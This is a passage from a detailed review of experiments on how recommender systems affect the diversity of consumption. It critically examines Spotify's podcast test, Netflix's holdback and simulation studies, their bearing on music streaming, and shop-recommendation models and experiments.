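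The fall in catalogue concentration is the easiest result to explain. Everyone in the control group with the same gender, age group and country saw the same ten podcasts. With 17 countries, seven age categories and four gender categories (both including "unknown"), there were at most 476 different lists for about 450,000 people, and many of those lists probably overlapped. Almost any personalised selection would spread plays more widely. The effect was larger for follows, where the Gini coefficient for the 200 most-followed podcasts fell from 0.588 to 0.450. Aridor and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that personalised recommendations disperse total consumption compared with non-personalised ones, which is a fair description as long as it includes that comparison.

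Nazari and colleagues found that the network's recommendations were less skewed towards popular podcasts than the demographic lists, and more evenly spread across categories. The recommendations as a whole were therefore broader, even though individual streamers seemed to listen more narrowly.

### Who counts as a streamer

Average entropy rose by 21% across all users but fell by 11.5% among those who streamed. The results differ because the average over all users counts people who streamed nothing as zeros, and the number of streamers rose by 36.3%. Multiplying 1.363 by 0.885 gives 1.206, which accounts for the 21% rise almost exactly.

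The rise among all users is a causal effect, since random assignment made the two full groups comparable, but it mostly reflects more people trying podcasts. The fall among streamers is closer to what people mean by narrowing, but the streamers in the two groups are not comparable. The recommendations influenced who streamed, so the treatment group's streamers include people who would have streamed nothing in the control group.

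Suppose there are 1,000 users in each group. In the control group, 48 stream something, with an average entropy of 0.62. In the treatment group, 48 similar users stream what they would have streamed anyway, and another 17 each try one podcast with a single category tag. Those 17 have an entropy of 0, so the average among streamers falls to 0.46, a drop of 26%. That is more than twice the drop in the experiment, although nobody's listening has become narrower. Holtz and colleagues recognise this problem and say the comparison among streamers is not causal.

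### Always-takers and compliers

To deal with this, they used principal stratification, which sorts people by what they would do under both conditions. Always-takers would stream a podcast whichever shelf they saw. Compliers would stream one only if the shelf was personalised, defiers would stream one only from the popular shelf, and never-takers would not stream either way. Comparing always-takers across the two groups would be fair, because being an always-taker doesn't depend on which shelf someone saw.

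Each person sees only one shelf, so we can't observe whether they would have streamed with the other. *Principal stratification analysis using principal scores* (Ding and Lu, 2016) sets out the method that Holtz and colleagues adapted. The method assumes monotonicity, meaning there are no defiers. Every streamer in the control group must then be an always-taker, so their average entropy can be measured directly. Streamers in the treatment group are a mixture of always-takers and compliers. Since 4.8% of people stream without personalised recommendations and 6.5% stream with them, about 74% of the treatment group's streamers are always-takers.

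To separate the mixture, Holtz and colleagues fitted one model to the control group, predicting who streams from their age group, gender and the age of their account. This gives each person a probability of being an always-taker. A second model, fitted to the treatment group, predicts who doesn't stream and gives the probability of being a never-taker. What remains is the probability of being a complier. Each streamer in the treatment group then gets a weight proportional to:

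P(always-taker) / [P(always-taker) + P(complier)]

The estimated effect on always-takers is the weighted average entropy of streamers in the treatment group minus the unweighted average in the control group. The estimate was an 11.3% decrease, with an interval from 10.0% to 12.3%.

This is causal only under a second assumption, principal ignorability. Among people of the same age group, gender and account age, always-takers and compliers in the treatment group must have the same expected entropy. That is hard to believe, because someone who would have found a podcast anyway may have arrived with several in mind, while someone who needed a personalised suggestion may have tried only that one.

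The agreement between 11.5% and 11.3% offers little reassurance, because the method could hardly have given a different answer. Age, gender, account age and the treatment together explain only 0.4% of the variation in who streamed, so almost everyone gets nearly the same weight and the weighted average is nearly the plain average. The same is true of the estimates for the number of streams. Holtz and colleagues report that always-takers streamed 0.082 fewer podcasts because of the treatment, and the raw difference between the streamers in the two groups, calculated from the published averages, is 0.081.

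How different would compliers have to be for selection to explain the whole fall in entropy? If always-takers kept their average of 0.62, compliers would need an average of about 0.35 to bring the mixture down to 0.549. Chen, Harhay and Li (2026), in *Beyond principal ignorability*, provide a way to judge whether such a gap is plausible. If some unmeasured trait is at most a times as common in one type of person as in the other, and changes expected entropy by a factor of at most b, the averages of the two types can differ by a factor of at most:

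ab / (a + b − 1)

A gap between 0.62 and 0.35 is a factor of about 1.8, which requires a and b to be about 3 each. A trait such as prior interest in podcasts would have to be three times as common among always-takers as among compliers and be associated with three times the entropy. That would be a strong influence, though entropy can easily differ by large factors when many people score 0. Selection could easily explain some of the fall, but it could explain all of it only in a fairly extreme case.

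Monotonicity is doubtful too. Someone might have played a famous show they recognised on the popular shelf but ignored ten unfamiliar podcasts on the personalised one. Ding and Lu say that the data cannot confirm either assumption and that every analysis of this kind should test how sensitive its results are to violations. Holtz and colleagues do not report such a test. They show that the weighted groups match on age, gender and account age, but the groups may still differ in other ways.

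### What entropy means after one or two podcasts

Users who streamed podcasts averaged only 1.60 streams in the control group and 1.52 in the treatment group (streams per user divided by the share of users who streamed). That is too few to show a person's range of interests, so much of the entropy must come from single streams divided among several category tags.

Multiple tags must have contributed at least about a third of the average entropy of 0.62. If every podcast had one tag, someone who streamed once would score 0 and someone who streamed twice would score at most ln 2, or 0.69. People averaged 1.60 streams, so average entropy would be highest if 60% of them streamed twice, in two different categories, and everyone else streamed once. The average would then be only 0.42.

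For streams that started on the Home screen, the minimum share of entropy that must come from podcasts having multiple tags is much higher, at roughly three-quarters. Control users who streamed from Home did so only 1.24 times on average, as expected given that the shelf disappeared after the first play. If each podcast had only one tag, that few streams could produce an average entropy of at most 0.17, but the reported figure is 0.654. Entropy on Home therefore largely measures how many tags creators gave a podcast.

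This matters because popular podcasts seem to have more tags than others. In the whole catalogue, 68% of podcasts have one tag and nearly all the rest have two or three, so the entropy of a single play of a randomly chosen podcast averages at most 0.38. Adding 0.17 for people who streamed more than once still leaves the total well below 0.654, so the podcasts that control users played from Home must have had more tags than usual. If popular podcasts generally have more tags, a recommender that moves people towards less popular ones will lower the entropy of their listening even if those podcasts are no narrower in subject.

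Holtz and colleagues concede that they cannot separate out the effect of tags. The small drop in streams per streamer may also have contributed to the fall in average entropy. In the extreme case where each of the missing 0.08 streams would have been someone's second podcast, in a new category and with one tag, the drop would lower average entropy by nearly 0.06, compared with an actual fall of 0.071. Comparing people with the same number of streams reduces this problem, but not the effect of tags.

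These calculations assume that the tables for entropy and for numbers of streams use the same data, but there are signs that they don't. The streaming rates imply about 48,000 streamers. The number of people in the entropy analysis is confidential, but the degrees of freedom printed under the table imply about 76,000. The average entropy over all users fits the larger number. The control group's average streams from Home and from elsewhere also add up to 0.089, not 0.077. Holtz and colleagues do not explain these differences, which may arise because only some tables count very short plays. If the entropy analysis included such plays, people in it may have sampled more podcasts than the averages of 1.5 to 1.6 suggest, and tags would matter somewhat less.

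The available evidence supports the claim that people who chose from the personalised shelf played podcasts from fewer listed categories, but one or two plays are not enough to show that their tastes narrowed.

### Why streamers also became less alike

Intragroup diversity measures how far each streamer's mix of categories is from the average mix. It tends to rise when individuals become narrower, because a smaller selection usually resembles the average less. Suppose plays are spread equally over four categories in total, and each person splits their plays equally between two of them. Everyone's cosine similarity to the average is 0.71, and the formula gives a score of 0.09. If each person instead plays only one category and the total stays equally spread, the similarity falls to 0.50 and the score rises to 0.25.

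The 6.0% rise in intragroup diversity and the 11.5% fall in entropy are therefore partly the same finding. The problem with tags also affects both. Someone who plays one podcast with four tags looks fairly similar to the average listener, while someone who plays one podcast with a single tag looks very different. If the treatment group's podcasts had fewer tags, its intragroup diversity score would rise even if people's choices of subject were no more varied.

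That is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The personalised recommendations covered the categories more evenly, and people in the same demographic group no longer saw the same ten podcasts. Both changes would make people's first podcasts differ more from each other. The Gini coefficient supports this interpretation because it is based on plays of individual shows, not tags. It doesn't compare listeners directly, but when nearly everyone plays only one or two shows, spreading plays over more shows makes two people less likely to have played the same one.

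### The Home screen and the rest of the app

Using Spotify's record of where each stream began, Holtz and colleagues estimated the effects separately for the Home screen and the rest of the app, such as search and people's own libraries:

| Change caused by or associated with personalised recommendations | Streams from Home | Streams from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Users who streamed a podcast | +59.2% (±4.6) | +12.6% (±2.9) |
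| Streams per user | +55.8% (±5.1) | +10.5% (±4.2) |
| Entropy among people who streamed from there | −17.7% (±1.1) | −3.3% (±1.8) |
| Intragroup diversity | +14.0% (13.3 to 14.7) | +0.4% (−0.2 to 1.0) |

(The paper prints the last increase as 0.040%, but its own scores, 0.769 and 0.772, give about 0.4%.)

Holtz and colleagues argue that the recommendations affected what people looked for on their own and suggest that such systems may change preferences. The increase in streams from outside the shelf is good evidence that the shelf also affected listening elsewhere.

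A change in preferences is only one possible reason, however. The shelf disappeared once someone had streamed or followed a podcast, so a person who enjoyed the first episode of a recommended show might well search for the second, or open it from their library if they had followed the show. That play would count as coming from elsewhere, though the person was continuing with the same recommendation. Holtz and colleagues do not report plays of new shows separately from further episodes of the recommended ones, which they would need to do to show that people had developed a taste for a type of podcast.

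The small fall in entropy outside Home has the same selection problem as the overall result. More people in the treatment group streamed podcasts outside Home, and the extra people may have had less varied listening than those who would have done so anyway. The treatment did not clearly change how much listeners differed from each other outside Home, where they searched for podcasts or opened them from their libraries.

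### Did the effects fade?

Holtz and colleagues kept following both groups until 17 July 2019 and repeated their analysis for successive periods of about two weeks. The differences in streaming, entropy and intragroup diversity quickly shrank, and some disappeared. They conclude that people return to their usual habits when personalised recommendations stop, and that a company could therefore "course correct" if it disliked the effects.

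Conditions changed several times after the test. Spotify briefly removed the "Podcasts to Try" shelf after 2 May to prepare it for general release. In mid-May it began testing how prominently to display podcast shelves. In late May it launched the personalised version of the shelf to all users, but no longer guaranteed it a position near the top of the screen. In early June it made podcast shelves more prominent for everyone.

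From late May, the former control group also received personalised recommendations. Even if these had permanently changed the listening of everyone who saw them, the gap between the groups would have narrowed as the control group caught up. A narrowing gap after the relaunch therefore can't show that the original effects had worn off.

The period from 3 to 17 May is much more informative, because neither group had the personalised shelf for most or all of it. A rapid drop in that period suggests that a lot of the extra listening depended on the shelf. The number of podcast recommendations that people saw on Home varied a great deal over these months, but it was almost identical in the two groups, so this variation would not create a false difference between them. It could still hide a real difference, because a person with a new interest in podcasts may not act on it if the app shows hardly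 any.

Many people in the treatment group had tried one podcast, and some of them presumably didn't like it. Even if the effect faded and their listening soon looked like everyone else's, that would be weak evidence of what happens after years of personalised recommendations. Holtz and colleagues also note that they could measure only the effects of short exposure.

### From podcast newcomers to music listeners

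The experiment provides strong evidence that, among people new to podcasts, suggestions based on their music attracted more listeners than a list of local favourites and spread plays over more shows. The evidence that each person's choices became narrower is weaker, for the reasons above. The experiment also measured this narrowing against recommendations of popular shows, not against having no recommendations.

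The experiment also doesn't show whether anyone's listening as a whole became less varied. Nobody in the sample had previously listened to podcasts on Spotify, so anyone who tried one added a new kind of audio to their listening there. Holtz and colleagues measured entropy only across podcast categories and did not report whether people's music listening changed.

Podcasts differ from songs in ways that affect variety. Nazari and colleagues say that a typical podcast lasts about ten times as long as a song, and that an active music listener plays about 20 times as many tracks in a day as an active podcast listener plays podcasts. People also replay songs often but rarely play a podcast twice. Listeners can skip a bad song within seconds, while an hour-long podcast is a bigger commitment, so they may be more willing to try unfamiliar music than unfamiliar podcasts.

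The experiment also tested recommendations for people whose podcast tastes Spotify knew nothing about. The network predicted those tastes from their music listening alone and produced a single fixed list of ten suggestions. A music recommender usually has months or years of a listener's plays and can keep adjusting as they listen. It could use that history to repeat what they already like, or to find unfamiliar music they are likely to enjoy.

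## The Netflix experiments on improving a recommender

For 60 days in early 2025, Netflix kept some subscribers on an old version of its recommender while it continued to improve everyone else's. Aridor and colleagues used this experiment to measure how a better recommender changes the concentration of viewing. Zielnicki and colleagues, a team with mostly the same members, estimated what would happen if Netflix went back to much cruder methods. Both studies cover films and television series, so applying their findings to music requires a separate argument.

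### What a cumulative holdback compares

The experiment included 8,559,252 subscribers and ran from February to April. The control group kept the recommender as it was before the test. The treatment group used the live version, which Netflix changed in twelve major ways during the test. Some changes gave particular rows of the home page their own ranking software. Others changed the data that the models use, made the models predict several outcomes together, or changed the weight given to each predicted outcome. Netflix made most of the changes near the start, and none altered the layout of the page.

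A test like this is a cumulative holdback. It holds a small group of users, typically 1% to 5%, back from all the changes, which measures their combined effect directly. Companies normally test each change by itself, and Spotify's *What is a Cumulative Holdback Evaluation?* explains why adding up those results can give the wrong total. Two changes that each raise listening by 1% may have overlapping effects and together raise it by less than 2%.

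The Netflix test compared good personalisation with slightly worse personalisation, whereas the control group in the podcast experiment got an unpersonalised popularity list. Even if viewing became less concentrated in the Netflix treatment group, both versions could still make viewing more concentrated than it would be with no recommendations.

The treatment also kept changing during the experiment, so the measured effect is that of a sequence of changes, and it is hard to say what any one of them did. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) list this problem among the unsolved ones for long experiments in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, which collects the views of 26 specialists, most of them from online platforms. They add that a recommender can change without any engineer touching it, because it retrains on new data. So a company could "freeze" the design of the software but let it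 keep learning from new viewing, or stop the learning too. In the second case, part of the live version's advantage would come from having more data on recent releases.

### Fewer superstars, more of the middle

Aridor and colleagues found that the top 5% of titles (the superstars) got a smaller share of both recommendations and plays in the treatment group. Most of the lost share went to the next 45% (the middle tail), while the share of the bottom half (the long tail) hardly changed. Among the superstars, the shift was largest for the most popular 1% of titles.

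The other main results, all as percentage changes from the control group, were:

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Concentration of recommendations (HHI) | −5.7% |
| Concentration of plays (HHI) | −1.2% |
| Hours viewed | +0.37% |
| Plays, counting each episode | +0.62% |
| Different titles played | +1.2% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |
| Plays per visit | +0.47% |
| Share of first plays in a session that came from recommendations | +0.5% |

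These effects are small, as one would expect from two months of updates to a mature system. A 1.2% fall in the HHI raises the effective number of titles (the number that would give the same concentration if all were watched equally) by 1.2%, for example from 200 to 202.4. The effects on engagement held steady or grew from week to week, so subscribers were probably not just reacting to something new.

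On Netflix in 2025, moderately popular titles gained and hits lost. This is evidence against the theory that hits and obscure items both gain at the expense of moderately popular ones.

### Why plays moved less than recommendations

The recommendations changed nearly five times as much as the plays did, partly because much viewing has little to do with what the home page suggests. Someone halfway through a series usually wants the next episode, and neither Netflix study counts the "continue watching" row as a recommendation. Other people search for a title by name or go to a list they saved earlier.

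Even people who choose from the home page ignore nearly everything on it. If Netflix replaces a blockbuster in the fourth row with a lesser-known thriller, the recommendations become less concentrated, but a viewer who was going to pick something from the first row will still watch the same thing.

Even some people who notice the change would have behaved the same way without it. Aridor and colleagues make this precise with a small theoretical model of three titles: a superstar, a middle-tail title and a long-tail title. A title's value to a viewer is the sum of its general appeal and the viewer's own taste for it. Watching nothing is worth 0. Netflix recommends one title, which adds a fixed bonus to its value at the moment of choice, and the viewer picks the option with the highest value.

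Here are four invented viewers who all like the middle-tail title best, with a bonus of 1. (The long-tail title is worth too little to any of them to matter.)

| Viewer | Value of the middle-tail title | Value of the superstar | Choice if Netflix recommends the superstar | Choice if Netflix recommends the middle-tail title |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2.0 | 0.2 | Middle-tail title | Middle-tail title |
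| Ben | 0.5 | 0.2 | Superstar | Middle-tail title |
| Cal | −0.5 | −1.5 | Nothing | Middle-tail title |
| Dee | −2.0 | −2.5 | Nothing | Nothing |

A better recommender might change what it shows to all four, but only Ben and Cal do anything different. Ana would have found her title anyway, and Dee isn't in the mood for television. Ben switches from one title to another, and Cal plays an extra one.

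The middle-tail title is worth −0.5 to Cal, less than watching nothing, and he plays it only because of the bonus. In the model, every play that a better recommender adds to the total is like Cal's, as the appendix proofs show. Aridor and colleagues treat the rise in engagement as the key test of whether the shift towards the middle serves viewers, but in their model the welfare gain comes from people like Ben, whose switch leaves total engagement unchanged. A more charitable reading is that the bonus is useful information that a title is better than it looks, but then the model ought to count it as part of what the viewer gets.

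### A recommender that falls back on hits

The model also explains why better technology should favour titles of middling popularity. It assumes that the recommender shows the superstar when it fails to identify a viewer's best title, and it justifies this default by popularity bias.

An appendix derives the default from a recommender that reasons statistically. The software knows each title's general appeal and gets a noisy signal of the viewer's own taste for it. It gives the title a score:

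score = general appeal + w × signal

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how precise the signal is. If tastes for each title have a variance of 1 across viewers, then w = α/(1 + α), where the precision α is the quality of the technology multiplied by the amount of data on the title. With a very poor signal, w is near 0 and each title's score depends almost entirely on its general appeal, so the system recommends the superstar to everyone.

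Suppose a superstar title has a general appeal of 1 and a viewer has no particular taste for or against it. A middle-tail title has a general appeal of 0, but this viewer's taste for it is 1.5, so it is the better choice. Even if the signals happen to be accurate, a precision of 1 gives them a weight of only 0.5. The middle-tail title then scores 0.75, below the superstar's 1, and the recommender shows the superstar. If precision triples, the weight rises to 0.75 and the middle-tail title scores about 1.13, so the recommender shows it instead.

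A long-tail title might have an appeal of −1 and a tenth of the data. To a viewer whose taste for it is 2.5, it is also worth 1.5. Tripling the quality of the technology raises the title's score only from about −0.77 to −0.42. The technology would have to become 40 times as good for this title, the viewer's favourite, to score as high as the superstar. Few viewers like a long-tail title best, so even a real improvement in finding them changes few recommendations. The middle tail gains most because it has both enough data and a large enough audience.

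### Which predictions were at risk

It would be easy to give the model too much credit for matching the data. Its central assumption, which Aridor and colleagues call middle-tail dominance, is that an improvement in technology adds more correctly matched viewers for the middle-tail title than for the long-tail one:

p_M × (gain in q_M) > p_L × (gain in q_L)

Here p is the share of viewers who like a title best and q is the chance that the recommender identifies them. The first prediction is that recommendations of the middle-tail title will grow more than those of the long-tail title. But in the model, each of these titles is recommended only to correctly matched viewers, so the two sides of the inequality are the growth in recommendations, and the prediction restates the assumption. The model also assumes the fall in recommendations of the superstar, since the superstar is recommended to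 every viewer the recommender fails to match, and better technology leaves fewer of them.

The statistical version in the appendix gives the assumption some independent support, but only for a range of recommender quality. Improving a crude recommender helps the superstar most. When the recommender is nearly perfect, the middle tail has little left to gain and the long tail benefits most. Aridor and colleagues believe that a mature system like Netflix's lies between these extremes, which is plausible, but they have no separate measure of its position. If the long tail had gained most in the experiment, one could have concluded that Netflix's technology was more advanced.

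The findings were easier to disprove than the theory. Recommendations could have shifted towards the hits or become polarised. Viewers could have searched for the blockbusters missing from their recommendations, in which case plays would not have shifted with the recommendations. People could also have relied less on recommendations, but the share of first plays that came from them rose slightly.

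The rise in engagement was more predictable than the shift in concentration, because Netflix had tested each of the twelve changes separately and picked those with evidence of a better experience for members. Aridor and colleagues say that the measures in the paper are not the core ones Netflix optimises, but changes that pass such tests would still be expected to raise viewing a little. The shift in concentration is more informative because nothing in the paper suggests that Netflix chose the changes to produce it.

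### Did the extra titles suit people?

Playing more titles could mean finding more good ones or abandoning more bad ones. Aridor and colleagues counted how many titles each person watched for at least 15, 30 or 45 minutes on the first day (or to the end, if the title was shorter). All three counts rose by 1.3%. The number of thumbs-up ratings rose by 0.57%.

Two of the averages fell slightly, however: the share of titles that people watched for 30 minutes and the share that got a thumbs-up. The shares watched for 15 and 45 minutes and the ratio of positive to negative ratings did not detectably change.

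The average can fall slightly even if nobody got worse suggestions. In both groups, the more titles a person played, the less they tended to like the later ones. If a better recommender leads people to try an extra title, they will often like it less than the others, which lowers the average. This is the same selection problem as in the podcast experiment.

To deal with this, Aridor and colleagues used Lee bounds. Lee (2008) developed the method in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* to study an American job training scheme. The scheme might raise wages, but it might also change who had a job, and people without one have no wage to compare. Lee estimates how many extra people the treatment brought into the sample, then bounds the effect by assuming first that they were the highest earners in the treated group and then that they were the lowest.

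Suppose 80% of the control group play at least ten titles and 81% of the treatment group do. The extra people make up 1.2% of the treatment group's ten-title viewers. Suppose also that 60% of ten-title viewers in both groups finish their tenth title. Among the treatment group's other ten-title viewers, the finishing rate is then 59.5% if all the extra people finished and 60.7% if none did. So the effect on people who would have played a tenth title anyway lies between −0.5 and +0.7 percentage points, and we can't tell whether it is positive or negative.

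Aridor and colleagues calculated bounds for the first title each person played, the second, and so on, but could not consistently tell whether the newly played titles were better or worse matches. The method is well suited to Netflix because the extra viewers are few. In the podcast experiment, extra listeners made up about a quarter of the treatment group's streamers, so the same bounds would have been far wider.

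Lee bounds also assume monotonicity, which here means that nobody plays fewer titles because of the better recommender. Aridor and colleagues consider this reasonable because engagement rose. But engagement can rise on average while some people play fewer titles. A series counts as one title however long it is, so a recommender that leads someone to watch nine seasons of a drama could keep them from starting three films.

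### Going back ten years

Testing Netflix's recommender against a much cruder one would require giving the cruder version to real subscribers. Zielnicki and colleagues simulated the cruder version instead, with a model based on viewing between 18 February and 25 March 2025 from a catalogue of around 7,000 titles.

The difficulty is to separate the effect of being recommended from taste. Netflix shows *Love Is Blind* to people it expects to like dating shows, so the fact that they watch it proves very little. In the model, each viewer picks one title or nothing each day. A title's value is the sum of three parts:

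- how well it matches the viewer's taste, which the model infers from the sequence of titles they have watched
- a bonus if Netflix recommended it, which depends on where on the page it appeared
- a random element

Zielnicki and colleagues estimate the bonus by comparing viewers who are identical in the recommender's model but were recommended different titles. These differences exist because Netflix adds some randomness to its recommendations to learn how viewers respond. If the model captures everything about a viewer that influenced both the recommendation and the choice, any remaining difference in viewing is the effect of the recommendation.

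They checked the model's predictions against a real experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. For five weeks, each group saw more of one category, such as films or unscripted shows, and less of everything else. The experiment measured where the demoted titles' lost viewers went. If those titles lose 100 viewers and 10 of them move to a particular promoted show, that show's diversion ratio is 0.1. The predicted ratios had a correlation of 0.86 with the real ones, which is a good result, but the changes in the experiment were about as large as those in Netflix's routine tests. Replacing the whole recommender is a much bigger change, and no experiment has checked the model's predictions for it.

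The simulations gave these changes from the current recommender:

| Replacement | Engagement | HHI of viewing | Gini coefficient of viewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% | −0.7% |
| The most popular titles | −12% | +42.5% | −0.1% |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% | +1.1% |

Engagement here means the chance that a person watches anything on a given day. With popularity ranking, the HHI would rise enough to cut the effective number of titles by 30%, but the Gini coefficient would fall slightly. A popularity list lifts the biggest titles, which dominate the HHI. It presumably takes few viewers from the thousands of rarely watched titles that weigh heavily in the Gini, because they had few to lose. Compared with a popularity list, Netflix's recommender therefore makes viewing much more diverse in the sense that the top titles dominate less, but this finding is weak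 evidence of how obscure titles fare.

Matrix factorisation was the method behind the winning entry for a $1 million prize that Netflix offered in 2006 for better recommendations. The simulation used a basic, untuned version that Netflix never ran. In Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?* (2026), Guy Aridor said only that "maybe" the recommenders of ten years ago made viewers cluster around the same titles.

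The simulations also assume that viewers would trust a crude recommender as much as the current one. Zielnicki and colleagues point out that viewers probably wouldn't, so the true loss of engagement would be larger than the simulated loss. The same reasoning suggests that the simulated rise in concentration is too large, since a popularity list would push viewers towards hits less strongly once they had learned to ignore it.

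Aridor and colleagues compare their 0.21% rise in days with a play to the estimated 4% gain since matrix factorisation, and find it is about a twentieth as large. Yet a decade contains sixty two-month periods, and sixty gains of that size would add up to nearly 13%. Either early 2025 was unusually productive for Netflix's engineers, or the changes took much longer to develop than the two months in which they appeared, or gains of this kind overlap and fade.

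### Why the right audience matters more than being shown

Zielnicki and colleagues also asked why people so often watch what Netflix recommends to them. They compared how likely viewers are to watch a title Netflix recommends to them with how likely an average viewer is to watch it without a recommendation. They attribute 51.3% of the gap to selection, meaning that the viewers Netflix chose were more likely to watch the title anyway. Another 6.8% is the effect a recommendation would have on an average viewer. The remaining 41.9%, which they call targeting, is the extra effect that recommendations have on the people who get them.

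The first figure shows how observational studies can mislead. By Netflix's own estimates, simply comparing viewers who were recommended a title with viewers who were not would make the effect of the recommendation look about twice as large as it is.

The third figure needs more caution because much of it comes from the form of the model. A given title in a given position gets the same bonus for all viewers, which multiplies everyone's odds of watching by the same factor. If a recommendation triples the odds, a viewer with a 0.1% chance of watching rises to 0.3%, and one with a 2% chance to 5.8%. The keener viewer gains far more in absolute terms, and the difference counts as targeting in the model. Real viewers may differ in how readily they follow suggestions, and Zielnicki and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves this out.

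Targeting added most for moderately popular titles. Very popular ones appeal to so many people that it hardly matters who sees them, and the most obscure may be too niche to target well. This agrees with the experiment but does not independently confirm it, because the two studies come from the same company and largely the same people, and the simulations use viewing data from weeks during the experiment.

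### Limits of the Netflix evidence

Everyone on both teams worked for Netflix during the research, one of them partly as a contractor and the rest as employees. Netflix has a commercial interest in the conclusion that better recommendations increase viewing and variety. This interest doesn't justify rejecting a randomised experiment on 8.5 million people, but outsiders can't rerun the analysis, and both papers give most results as percentage changes without the underlying levels. Netflix runs holdbacks periodically, and a single one can't show whether a fall in concentration is typical. Interference between the two groups could also have affected the results.

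The experiment bundled twelve changes together, which makes its result hard to interpret. Aridor and colleagues treat them all as improvements in how well the recommender infers taste, but some changed the weights on what the software tries to predict. If Netflix had decided, for example, to give less weight to immediate plays and more to whether people finish what they start, the recommendations could have moved away from hits because the goal had changed. The experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of better inference, and some of the twelve changes may even have increased concentration.

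Aridor and colleagues found the same pattern whether they ranked titles by both groups' plays or only by the control group's, but the labels still need careful interpretation. In a catalogue of 7,000 titles, the top 5% is 350 titles and the middle tail is the next 3,150, starting with the title in 351st place, which is hardly obscure. A shift towards the middle tail might therefore mean more viewers for well-known series, or for films that few people have heard of.

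The experiment measured how concentrated viewing was across the catalogue, not the range of what each person watched. Its closest measure of individual diversity is the number of different titles watched, which rose by 1.2%. That was more than the rise in total plays, so people spread their viewing over slightly more titles, but the extra titles could all be of one kind. For example, a horror fan who used to see a blockbuster comedy at the top of the page might now see a moderately popular horror film. If Netflix does this for every taste, viewing becomes less concentrated while each person's range of genres shrinks. The experiment is evidence against the fear that recommenders push everyone towards the same hits, at least when a good one is improved, but it doesn't test whether they trap people in filter bubbles.

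### Would music behave the same way?

The basic mechanism in Aridor and colleagues' model probably applies to music. Music recommenders also have popularity bias, and anything that lets them learn more from the same number of plays should help tracks with some data but not much.

Luminate's *2025 Year-End Music Report* (2026) counts 253 million tracks on streaming services worldwide, about 88% of which had 1,000 streams or fewer in the year. Applied to this catalogue, the Netflix cut-offs would class the top 12.7 million tracks as "superstars", including some with fewer than 10,000 streams that year. The middle tail would extend down to tracks with 100 streams or fewer.

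In practice, the tracks most like Netflix's middle tail may be the 541,000 with between 1 million and 50 million streams, which make up 0.2% of the catalogue and account for 49.4% of all streaming. The Netflix result suggests that a better recommender would move listeners from the biggest hits to these tracks. An analysis with a 5% cut-off would not detect that shift, because both groups would count as superstars. A study of music would have to define its groups by number of streams or use much finer percentiles.

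Most music tracks also have so little data that, under the model, no realistic improvement would help them. But music recommenders can analyse the sound, and better audio analysis could improve the precision of the signal more for unpopular music than for hits. The assumption that moderately popular items gain most could then be wrong, and less popular tracks could benefit too.

The other large difference between film and music is repetition. Zielnicki and colleagues note that a viewer who finishes a film has to find something new, and their simulated recommenders never suggest a title the person has already watched. A song can remain the right recommendation for years. If a music service gets better at inferring taste, part of that improvement may come from predicting when someone wants to hear an old favourite, and more plays would then go to songs the listener already knows. This would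 make total listening more concentrated if people's old favourites are mostly hits, and less concentrated if they are scattered across the catalogue.

Plays probably follow recommendations more closely on automatic music streams than on Netflix, so a 5.7% fall in the concentration of recommendations might reduce the concentration of plays there by well over 1.2%.

A music service could test this with a cumulative holdback. Spotify's search team already uses the method, which the company describes as the team's most advanced stage of testing. The service would need to report how concentrated plays were in each group and, to test for filter bubbles, how varied each person's listening was.

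## Experiments in shops, news and music charts that found other effects

In the podcast and Netflix experiments, plays became less concentrated on the most popular items. But in 2013, when an online shop showed recommendations to some customers and not to others, the recommendations made sales more concentrated. Two researchers at the Wharton School had predicted this with a simple model.

### How people can discover more while sales concentrate

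Fleder and Hosanagar (2008), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, imagine a shop that sells two products, white and black, to customers with similar tastes. Without recommendations, each customer buys white with probability p. The recommender suggests whichever product has sold more so far, and each customer follows the suggestion with probability r. The chance that the next customer buys white is therefore p(1 − r) + r when white is ahead and p(1 − r) when black is ahead.

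Suppose p is 0.7 and r is 0.5. White's chance of being bought is 0.85 when it leads and 0.35 when it trails. Each purchase affects later recommendations, and in the long run white's share of sales settles at one of those two values. It settles at 85% about 73% of the time. In the remaining cases, black sells well early on by chance, the recommender keeps suggesting it, and it ends up with 65% of sales even though most customers prefer white. On average, the Gini coefficient rises from 0.20 to 0.30.

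The model covers only one group of similar customers, so it doesn't show that sales across a whole shop will concentrate. If a second group preferred black just as strongly, each group could end up buying its own favourite 85% of the time. The groups would then differ more from each other, but total sales would still be evenly split.

To allow for varied tastes, Fleder and Hosanagar also simulated a market with 50 customers and 50 products on a two-dimensional map. Customers prefer products close to them but can buy only those they know about, which at first are mostly mainstream products near the centre. A recommendation permanently makes the customer aware of a product and briefly makes them more likely to buy it. Customers can buy the same product repeatedly, as people replay songs on a streaming service.

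They tested two versions of collaborative filtering. The standard version finds the customers whose purchases are most similar to yours and recommends what they have bought most. The discounted version divides each product's sales among those customers by its sales to everyone, so it favours products that are unusually popular with people like you. These are the averages over 1,000 simulated markets:

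| | No recommendations | Standard version | Discounted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of sales | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Products each customer knows about | 6.0 | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| Different products each customer buys | 1.67 | 1.47 | 1.83 |

With the discounted version, customers bought a wider range of products, but total sales became slightly more concentrated because the products they discovered already sold well to others. With the standard version, customers also learned of more products but bought fewer different ones, even though they could truthfully have said that the recommender introduced them to new things.

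The results also depend on how persuasive the recommendations are. When recommendations made customers aware of products but gave them no extra push to buy, the standard version raised the Gini by only 1.4%, and the discounted version lowered it by 1.4%.

### An online shop with and without recommendations

Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, tested the prediction with data from the Canadian website of one of North America's five largest retailers. For two weeks in August 2013, the retailer randomly assigned visitors to one of three groups. The control group of 876,301 saw no recommendations. Another 137,167 saw a panel headed "People who purchased this item also purchased" whenever they looked at a product, and 124,770 saw a similar panel based on views instead of purchases. The panels usually showed six products.

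The recommendations were less personal than those in the podcast experiment. The software used a visitor's earlier views or purchases, but it showed the same suggestions to every new visitor who looked at the same product. About half of the visitors were new, and most came only once.

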